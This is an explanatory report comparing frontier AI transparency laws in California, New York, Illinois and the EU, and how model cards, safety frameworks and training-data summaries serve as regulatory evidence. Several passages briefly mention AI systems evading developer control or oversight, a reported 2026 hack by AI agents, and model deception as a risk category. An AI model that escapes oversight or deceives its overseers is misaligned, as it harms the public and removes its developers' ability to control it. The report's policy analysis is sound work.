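# Standard technical reports for frontier AI developers and their use as regulatory evidence

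## What the laws require developers to report

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI systems among the most capable anyone can currently build, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models. The companies that train them have published documents about them for years. A new model usually comes with a model card, which describes the model, its purpose and how the company tested it. Most of the larger companies also publish a safety framework, which sets out how they assess and reduce severe risks. At first, companies mostly chose whether to write these documents and what to include. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since passed laws requiring many of them, and from January 2027 a company that releases a model in all four places will have to report to four sets of authorities.

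### Four laws

California was the first US state to pass such a law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their models for safety, keep the ability to shut them down and undergo annual outside audits (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 53 relies on disclosure instead and does not set a level of safety that a model must reach before release. The opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) state that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

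*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains this choice by an "evidence dilemma". A legislature that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting leaves the public exposed. Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to produce the missing evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence that supports it, and government bodies check the companies' claims.

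Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that she had negotiated with lawmakers (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with one that closely follows California's law. Illinois came third, with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026 and that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits.

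The EU AI Act is a much broader law that covers many kinds of AI products and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the EU Code) accompanies the Act, and signing it is voluntary. A developer can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code or in some other way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk," a term from the Act.

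| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations for the systemic-risk duties |
| Revenue test for the fullest duties | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | None |
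| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | AI Office of the European Commission |
| Start of duties | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement 2 August 2026 |
| Highest main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

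Lawyers disagree about how much the state laws have in common. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard, whereas Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions are partly right. The three laws share their main definitions almost word for word and require nearly the same documents, but the recipients, some deadlines and the penalties differ. A developer can therefore write most of a report once but still has to file it several times.

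### Who has to report

The states define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, which must be more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. The count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies to an earlier model. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to exceed that threshold, so it can be one before it has a finished model to report on.

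How much the company must report then depends on its revenue. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. It must provide every document that the state laws list. A smaller frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it deploys a model, must report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. Oddly, the main civil penalty clause in all three states covers only large frontier developers, so a well-funded start-up with few sales would have duties under these laws but would not face that penalty for ignoring them.

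New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities there. New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. Each company must file a disclosure statement listing its owners, offices and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. It risks a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a valid filing. The statement identifies which companies the authority should expect reports from, but contains no information about their models. Both states will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

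The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the three states' threshold, has systemic risk. The provider may contest the presumption, and the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold. Revenue does not affect the classification. A model that counts as a frontier model in the three states will therefore nearly always be subject to the heavier EU duties if its developer offers it in Europe, but many models subject to those duties will carry no obligations under the state laws.

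### When the duties begin

California's duties have applied since the start of 2026, and all of New York's begin on 1 January 2027. Summaries of the Illinois law differ on its dates. Davis Wright Tremaine places the disclosure statement and the whistleblower rules in 2027 and the framework and audit in 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* dates "many substantive compliance obligations" to 2028. The comparison chart in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists only the disclosure statement under 2027. A compliance officer who read nothing else could easily conclude that Illinois expects no reports about models until 2028.

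The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Only two duties have a later start date: the safety framework, and the annual audit, which begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The provisions on transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports and false statements have no start date of their own, so on an ordinary reading they take effect with the law itself.

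A large developer's transparency report must summarise the risk assessments carried out under its safety framework, but Illinois does not require a framework until a year later, so this part of the report is arguably not due until then either. This would matter little in practice, because any developer of that size already needs a published framework for California and will need one for New York on the same day that the Illinois law starts.

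The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, obtain access to a model, order a recall and impose fines. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

These laws may soon change. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. New York's new office may add reporting requirements by regulation. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody has formally introduced the bill yet. Under its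 own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

Most of the reporting in the three states turns on the term "catastrophic risk", and they define it in the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must have done at least one of these things:

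- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a human had done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property loss. (Wiley's summary of the New York law adds a condition to the third item, that the model evade control in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. In the amending bill that the New York State Senate publishes, those words belong to the definition of a critical safety incident.)

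This is a high bar, largely because the harm must come from a single incident. If criminals used a model to commit a thousand unrelated frauds of $2 million each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no one fraud would come near the threshold. Serious single events can also fall short of it. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the 2026 hack by OpenAI's AI agents. Lawmakers meant to single out the worst outcomes, so a developer can comply fully and still have no duty to report on much of what worries people about its models.

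Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most advanced general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the harm must be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial damage. The Code narrows it somewhat by requiring signatories always to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, meaning the large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Signatories must also look for other risks. The state definition has rough counterparts to the first three risks but not to manipulation, so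 a developer who wrote a risk report with only that definition in mind would probably leave manipulation out.

### How a company document becomes evidence

A company's account of its own model is weak evidence on its own because the company has an interest in making the model look good. The state laws strengthen that evidence mainly by attaching consequences to what the account contains.

All three laws prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A large frontier developer must also not mislead anyone about whether it is carrying out and complying with its own framework. These rules also cover statements outside the documents that the laws require, so a statement in a blog post or press interview could violate them, just as one in a model card could.

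An exception covers statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a model card says that a model gives no expert-level help with biological weapons. If the company had test results suggesting that it does, the Attorney General has an obvious case. If a competent test simply missed the ability, the exception probably protects the company even though the statement was wrong. The card is therefore good evidence of what the company was willing to assert on a known date and at some legal risk, but much weaker evidence that the assertion is true. Similarly, under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

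A large developer must also comply with the safety framework it publishes. In all three states, failing to do so is itself a violation; New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) lists it alongside false statements and missing reports. This rule makes a case much easier to prove. If a company's framework promises outside testing before every release, and the company releases a model without it, the Attorney General needs to show only that the company broke its promise, not that the model was dangerous. The drawback is that penalties for broken promises give companies a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones.

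Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. For an Illinois audit report, the retention period is as long as a frontier model remains deployed, plus five years. Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk go to the authorities in confidence, and all three states exempt them from their public-records laws.

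The laws seem weak on the "verify" part of "trust but verify". None of the three statutes expressly entitles the authority receiving the reports to demand the unredacted text. An attorney general would presumably have to obtain it through an investigation or a lawsuit. The redaction provisions also don't require a developer to keep the test records behind a published claim, although a company that hopes to rely on the good-faith exception has strong reason to keep them. By contrast, signatories of the EU Code agree to give the AI Office their full, unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, and to keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years.

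Only the state attorneys general can sue for the main civil penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws expressly create no right for private persons to sue over a violation. But all three laws leave existing legal remedies intact, so a plaintiff in an ordinary negligence case might well cite a company's model card as evidence against it.

### The idea of a report catalogue

The documents these four laws require overlap a good deal because they draw on largely the same facts: what the model can do, how the developer tested it, what safeguards it has and what has gone wrong. A report catalogue is a fixed set of standard reports, each with a defined purpose, contents, trigger and readership. A developer could use it to meet several legal duties without writing a new document for each authority. None of the four laws creates a catalogue, but the state laws take a small step towards one by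 allowing a developer to publish its transparency report, the public document due when it deploys a model, as part of a model card. A catalogue might contain the following reports.

| Report | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Model card or transparency report | What is this model, what is it for, and how did the developer test it? |
| Training-data summary | What material did the developer train the model on? |
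| Safety framework | How does the developer assess and reduce severe risks across all its models? |
| Model Report (EU) or other risk report | Why does the developer consider this model's risks acceptable? |
| Evaluation report | What did a particular test measure, by what method, and with what result? |
| Validation report | Do people who did not build the model or test find it fit for its stated purpose? |
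| Internal-use report | What risks come from models that the company uses itself? |
| Incident report | What went wrong, when, and why does it count as an incident? |
| Audit report | Did the developer do what the law and its own framework require? |
| Attestation | Who vouches for a particular claim, and on what basis? |

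## Model cards, transparency reports and training-data summaries

Model cards were originally one- or two-page descriptions of models that did a single job. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2019) proposed the format and gave two examples, one for a model that detected smiles in photographs and one for a model that rated how abusive online comments were. A card had nine sections: basic details, intended use, factors that might affect performance (such as a person's age or skin type), performance measures, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor performance for some of them. They also hoped that cards would discourage people from using a model for purposes it did not suit.

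General-purpose models do not fit this format well. Nobody can list everything that people will do with a chatbot, and its behaviour depends partly on the filters, instructions and tools that the developer puts around the model. Developers therefore began to write system cards, which cover a model and its safeguards together. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with safeguards that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos, with looser safeguards, only to vetted people and organisations. A card about the model alone would omit this difference, which is important for judging the risk of the release.

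System cards also change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 had a change log within two days, mostly recording corrections of small errors such as the wrong model name on some charts. OpenAI made a more substantive change to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication. It expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, explaining that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists an addendum to that card for a further model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

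A regulator who wants to know what a company claimed on the day of a release needs the original, dated version and every later correction and addendum. Signatories of the EU Code agree to keep earlier versions of their model documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market. New York's law has no such rule for transparency reports, and its duty to keep unredacted text covers only redacted passages, not wording the developer later changed.

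### Describing a model and arguing that it is safe

Most of a model card describes what the model produces, how it scored on tests or which requests it refuses. An argument that the model is safe enough to release has to connect such facts to that conclusion. A safety case does this explicitly, step by step. System cards usually contain some of the argument but rarely all of it.

Anthropic's treatment of biological weapons is a fair example. The company judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to design new ones. This finding covers only the model's ability. To conclude that the release is acceptable, one must also believe that the safeguards on Fable would stop the person with the basic background, that they would withstand determined attempts to get round them, and that the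 remaining risk is tolerable. The card's executive summary says only that Fable 5.1 has the same biological protections as Fable 5, so the reader must consult the earlier model's card for details of the safeguards.

The card relies even more on another document for alignment risk, the danger that the model itself acts against its developer's wishes. Anthropic set out its main argument in a separate Risk Report in August 2026. The card updates that argument and gives the current estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm, which the company has raised from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next card in the series, Mowshowitz (2026) titles his notes on the equivalent section "Alignment Risk Update as a Delta", where "delta" means a change from an earlier version. Someone who read only the card would learn that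 the estimate had risen but would miss much of the reasoning behind the earlier one.

Interpreting individual test results also requires judgement. In a test of simulated influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test no longer seemed to separate stronger models from weaker ones and because its targets were simulated people. These reasons are sensible, but a more cautious company might have treated the same score as a warning. The card is useful here mainly because Anthropic published both the score and its interpretation.

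### The transparency report in the state laws

Compared with a 200-page system card, the state laws ask for very little. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, or at the same time. California's SB 53 has the same list of contents:

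- the developer's website;
- a way for a person to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the types of output it supports, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

A smaller frontier developer can stop there. Its whole report could fit on a postcard and would contain nothing about how it trained or tested the model. A large frontier developer must add four summaries:

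- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its safety framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- how far third-party evaluators took part;
- the other steps it took to fulfil the framework for this model.

The law does not define how much detail a summary needs or prescribe a method for the underlying tests. The item on third-party evaluators does not require a developer to use any for a particular model, so "none" would be a complete answer, although using none might put the company in breach of its own framework.

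When the report is due depends on what counts as deploying a model and what counts as a "substantial" modification. To "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving testers early access does not count if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Selling access to a small group of approved customers appears to count, so a company could not avoid the report by calling its release limited. The developer mostly decides which modifications are "substantial", and its safety framework must describe how it does so. Companies now update their models every few weeks, so a developer with a broad definition of a minor update could publish noticeably fewer reports than its competitors.

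The larger companies can put all this in the system card that they write anyway.

### The EU's Model Documentation Form

The EU requires far more information about a model but makes very little of it public. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, except for free and open-source models without systemic risk. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form for this purpose. Signatories may fill in the Form or record the same information in another way, and they must keep it up to date.

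Boxes beside each item in the Form show whether the information is for downstream providers, the AI Office or national authorities. Downstream providers, the Code's term for companies that build products on the model, receive their items without asking. They can also request further information they need to understand the model's abilities and limits or to comply with the Act, and the model's provider should normally answer within 14 days. The AI Office receives its items only on request. It must state its legal basis and purpose, and may ask only for what is strictly necessary for its task at the time. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office, typically when they are examining a high-risk product that one company has built on another's model.

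The Code's Model Documentation Form has no column for information intended for the public. Signatories must publish contact details that the AI Office and downstream providers can use to request information, but the Code only encourages them to consider publishing more.

Different readers can get the same information at different levels of precision. The AI Office can obtain the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) to at least two significant figures, whereas national authorities and downstream providers get a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. For training compute, the AI Office gets two significant figures, national authorities get an order of magnitude, and downstream providers get nothing. This is a sensible compromise between oversight and trade secrecy. The state laws have no equivalent, and in New York a developer either publishes an item or redacts it.

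Of the state laws' seven items, only the list of supported languages has no counterpart in the EU documents, because the Form covers language only as a characteristic of the training data. The four summaries for large developers also have no counterpart in the Form, which does not cover risks or safety tests. For models with systemic risk, that information goes into the separate Model Report. The Form is also meant to be brief, with recommended lengths of 20 words for the model's architecture, 100 for its design specifications and 400 for the training process.

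### One system card against both lists

Anthropic's card of 1 September 2026 is a reasonable test of how far a public document meets these two sets of requirements. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a replacement for the model on 9 November, but Mowshowitz's contents list suggests that the new card keeps the same chapter order. The September card's introduction describes the model and its training, and the later chapters cover tests.

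| New York requirement | What the card contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Address on the cover | Present |
| Way to contact the developer | Link to a support page | Present |
| Release date | Date on the cover, not labelled as the release date | Thin |
| Languages | "Multilingual", with a warning that quality varies; no list in the introduction | Thin |
| Types of output | Text only | Present |
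| Intended uses | General references to coding, knowledge work and problem-solving | Thin |
| Restrictions on use | Link to the Usage Policy; account of the subjects that safeguards block | Present |
| Risk assessments | Chapters on weapons, autonomy, alignment and cyberattacks | Present |
| Results of assessments | A conclusion for each main risk, with supporting tests | Present |
| Third-party involvement | Most tests in-house; outside testers include the research group METR | Present |
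| Other steps under the framework | Safeguards, monitoring and outside testing, in several places | Present but scattered |

The card is strongest on the four summaries, which take the most work, and thin on three entries that are easy to complete. An official would have to infer the release date from the cover and might not find a plain statement of what the model is for. Anthropic could fix all three entries in half a page, and a standard first page for every card would spare both developers and officials this problem.

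The card fares much worse when checked against the Form. The table below covers the Form's main fields, and its last column refers to the card's introduction.

| Field in the EU Form | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers | Anthropic's public card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider and model name | Yes | Yes | Yes | Present |
| EU release date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Absent |
| Architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Thin: "large language model" |
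| Number of parameters | Figure | Range | Range | Absent |
| Types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Thin: output only |
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Present, by link |
| Intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Thin |
| Technical means of integration | No | No | Yes | Absent |
| Stages and methods of training | Yes | Yes | No | Thin |
| Reasons for main training choices | Yes | Yes | No | Absent |
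| Types and sources of data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Thin |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | Yes | Yes | No | Thin |
| Data cleaning and processing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Thin |
| Amount of data | Two figures | One figure | No | Absent |
| Checks for illegal or unsuitable data | Yes | Yes | No | Thin: "due diligence" |
| Checks for bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No | Absent |
| Training time | Days | Range | No | Absent |
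| Training compute | Two figures | Order of magnitude | No | Absent |
| Energy for training | Yes | Yes | No | Absent |

None of these gaps is a breach, because the Code does not require Anthropic to publish the information. The company may well have supplied all of it to those entitled to see it. But the gaps show how little outsiders can learn from a public card about how a company made its model. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the June release of Fable 5, had already listed the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

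The most awkward omission is training compute, which all four laws use to decide which models they cover. Without it, an outsider can't tell from the card whether Fable 5.1 is above the threshold. That is hardly in question for this model, because Anthropic names SB 53 and the EU Code among the regimes that its compliance framework serves, but it would be if a company released a large model without saying whether the laws applied.

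The section on data shows that a form can draw out information that free prose omits. Anthropic trained the model on openly available web content, on datasets from both public and private sources, and on synthetic material that other AI models had produced. It removed duplicates and used classifiers to filter the data. Its web crawler follows websites' instructions to crawlers and does not enter password-protected pages. The description does not state whether Anthropic also used its customers' conversations. The EU Form has a tick box for user data, so whoever fills it in has to answer. OpenAI does mention users in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), but in a paragraph so general that it could describe almost any chatbot. The equivalent paragraph in the later GPT-5.6 card opens in nearly the same words.

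### Training-data summaries

Two laws require developers to publish more than this about their data. Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model, including open-source models, must publish a summary of its training content. The Commission's template for the summary, issued in July 2025, sorts data into public datasets, private datasets from third parties, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and data from other sources. The Form's categories come from this template. Providers do not have to name individual works, but for crawled data they must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken from them. Small companies can give a shorter list.

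California's AB 2013, a 2024 law separate from SB 53, applies to generative AI of any size. Since January 2026, developers have had to post documentation on their websites that covers, among other things:

- the sources of the datasets and how they serve the system's purpose;
- the number of data points, in general terms;
- whether the data include personal information;
- whether the data include anything under copyright, trademark or patent;
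- whether the developer bought or licensed the data;
- how the developer cleaned or processed the data;
- when the developer collected the data;
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

The Californian list requires more specific disclosures about copyright and licensing than the state frontier laws require on any subject. But there is no template, so each company chooses its own layout and level of detail.

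Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, argue that data transparency laws suffer from three fallacies. They say lawmakers ask for information that does not serve their stated goals (a specification gap), fail to ensure that companies supply it accurately (an enforcement gap), and assume that publishing it will change how companies behave (an impact or outcome gap). Some of these criticisms are stronger than others.

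The size of the specification gap depends on the goal. Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a company trained a model on her book. AB 2013 requires the company to disclose whether its training data include copyrighted material. Copyright arises as soon as someone creates a work, so the answer will be yes for any model trained on large parts of the web, and she learns nothing from it. The EU summary might name a website that hosts her book, but not the book. As Shen and colleagues point out, she needs "membership access", a way to submit a text and learn whether it was in the training data. No current law requires that. It would be costly to provide and might expose trade secrets, and partial overlaps between texts make even a yes-or-no answer difficult.

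Other goals require less detailed disclosure. The general description that AB 2013 requires, if true, is enough for someone who only wants to avoid products trained on personal information. Shen and colleagues concede this in their comparison of goals and disclosures. They also warn that the data alone can't show whether a model is biased, because a developer can correct for a skewed dataset during training and representative data don't guarantee an unbiased model.

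Critics of AB 2013 have a strong case on enforcement. The law assigns no agency to enforce it. The attorney general would probably have to sue under California's general Unfair Competition Law, where penalties of up to $2,500 per violation are tiny compared with the fines the Commission can impose. Private plaintiffs would have an even harder time, because they must show that they lost money from the company's failure to disclose, not from its use of their work, and they can win only an injunction or restitution. An honest disclosure may also provide evidence for copyright or privacy lawsuits. A company that weighed only the legal risks could rationally decide to disclose as little as possible.

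Food labels, a popular model for AI transparency, are a discouraging precedent. Shen and colleagues recount that the US Food and Drug Administration found in 1994 that 48% of sampled products misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped checking labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Training-data summaries are harder to check, because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in food but nobody can reliably reconstruct a training set from the finished model's outputs. A model may have absorbed a text without ever reproducing it.

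The EU is better placed on this point than one would expect from Shen and colleagues' general argument. The AI Office can request the data sections of the Form and compare them with the public summary. Both come from the same company, so their agreement would not prove either one true. But a contradiction would be easy to spot, and the company would risk a fine for incorrect information.

AB 2013 also faces a constitutional challenge. At the end of December 2025, the AI developer xAI sued California's attorney general, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak and is too vague. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no provision for redacting trade secrets, so a victory for xAI on the trade-secret argument would not necessarily threaten the state laws on frontier models.

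There is less evidence on the third gap. Shen and colleagues draw on earlier research into mandatory disclosure, including Ben-Shahar and Schneider's finding that most people neither understand nor use the information that disclosure laws produce. AB 2013 took effect between OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6, yet their data paragraphs are nearly identical, which fits this pessimistic view. This is weak evidence, though, because a company can comply with AB 2013 in a separate document and leave its system cards unchanged. It is also too early to judge the EU summary, since enforcement has barely begun.

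### How complete model cards are

Several research groups have tried to measure how much developers disclose across many models. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, began by examining the documents for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 headings, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight. The frontier developers also differed in emphasis. Meta, for instance, wrote at length about Llama 4's environmental footprint, while xAI concentrated on how Grok 4.1 refuses requests and resists attack.

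The Hugging Face cards were stronger than Anthropic's on technical detail but weaker on safety and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and computing requirements. Roughly 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially, and only about 20% dealt with interpretability. The technical detail may be there because people who share a model need to tell others how to run it. A company that sells access to a closed model doesn't need to do that, but regulators and the press ask it about the model's dangers.

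Mamirov and colleagues then built a scoring system. It divides 100 points among eight subjects:

| Subject | Points |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25 |
| Critical risks | 20 |
| Model details | 15 |
| Training data | 15 |
| Intended use | 10 |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5 |
| Risk mitigations | 4 |

Software searched the public web for documents on each item within these subjects. Three language models then labelled the information as detailed, only mentioned or absent, and the majority label was used. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total. Leading companies, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

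The largest losses were for missing safety information. Each subject was worth four points per model, or 200 points across the 50 models. The models lost 148 points on deceptive behaviour, 124 on hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and 116 on child safety. The new state laws will do little to fill these gaps, because none of these subjects falls squarely within the state definition of catastrophic risk, except where deception helps a model escape control.

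The same weights give a rough idea of how little the basic transparency report contains. A report with only the seven items would score 11.5 out of 100: one point for naming the developer, half a point for the release date, two for outputs, five for intended uses and three for restrictions. Contact details and languages would earn nothing.

These scores measure whether information is present but not whether it is correct, and the paper reports no comparison of the language models' labels with human readers' labels. The weights are also a matter of opinion, as Mamirov and colleagues partly acknowledge when they discuss whether companies might write documentation to raise their scores. Their more durable suggestion is that every high-impact model's documentation contain a core set of 20 to 30 fields in a machine-readable format. Regulators could then compare models without first working out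 which of 97 headings to look under.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a study led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies on 100 indicators, which range from the data and computing power behind a model to its use after release. In the 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40 from 58 the year before. The researchers added new indicators and assessed several companies for the first time, which may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and how people use their models.

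xAI thus came near the top of one ranking and joint last in the other within the same month. The two studies put different questions to different evidence. Mamirov and colleagues give almost half their points to risks and safety tests, which xAI covers in its model cards, and none directly to training compute or to how people use the model after release. A regulator who wanted to adopt a completeness score would first have to decide which of these subjects a developer owes the public.

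## Safety frameworks and model risk reports

Safety frameworks and model risk reports, which people often confuse, both deal with whether a model's risks are acceptable, whereas a model card mostly describes the model. A safety framework sets out in advance how a developer will judge severe risks and respond to them. In a model risk report, the developer argues that a particular model's risks were acceptable under that framework on a particular date. A company usually has one framework for all its models but needs a new or updated risk report for each major release.

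Safety frameworks and model risk reports can be confused because both discuss thresholds, tests and safeguards. Companies also use different names for their frameworks, including "responsible scaling policies", "preparedness frameworks" and "frontier safety frameworks". The main difference is that a risk report is about specific models, while a framework applies to a company's models more generally.

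A safety framework is good evidence of what a company promised, but no evidence that any particular model is safe. A risk report offers evidence about a model, but measures it against the framework's standard. If that standard is low, even an honest report can show only that the model met a low standard. An official judging a release therefore needs the framework as well as the report, to see what the standard was and whether the company has changed it.

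The three state laws require a framework but no separate risk report. The closest equivalent is the four summaries in a large developer's transparency report, which only the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires in a machine-readable format. Signatories of the EU Code's safety chapter write both a framework and a risk report.

### The ten matters in SB 53

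In August 2024, METR compared the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written voluntarily. All three set capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a model would need new safeguards) and covered protection against model theft and safeguards on release. For its second comparison, METR (2025) had nine more companies' policies to examine.

SB 53 turned this custom into a duty. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters:

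1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework;
2. setting and assessing the thresholds that show whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying safeguards based on the results;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
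6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

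Items 2 to 4 are the core. Under them, the company measures what a model can do, applies safeguards to match, and then decides whether to go ahead. But the statute does not specify any threshold or safeguard, or require a company to hold back a dangerous model. A company could arguably describe its approach to item 5 by writing that it never uses outside assessors.

Answers to the same item can therefore differ greatly in value. A framework might promise extra safeguards for models with "severe cyber capabilities". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies to adapt, sets its first cyber threshold at a model that can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Both versions address item 2, but only METR's would let an outsider with the test results work out whether a model had reached the threshold.

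A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This leaves a gap, because a company could loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and publish the change four weeks later. The statute doesn't settle whether this is allowed, but an attorney general could argue that the company must comply with the framework it has published, and so with the old version until the new one appears.

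### New York's wording and the EU's contents

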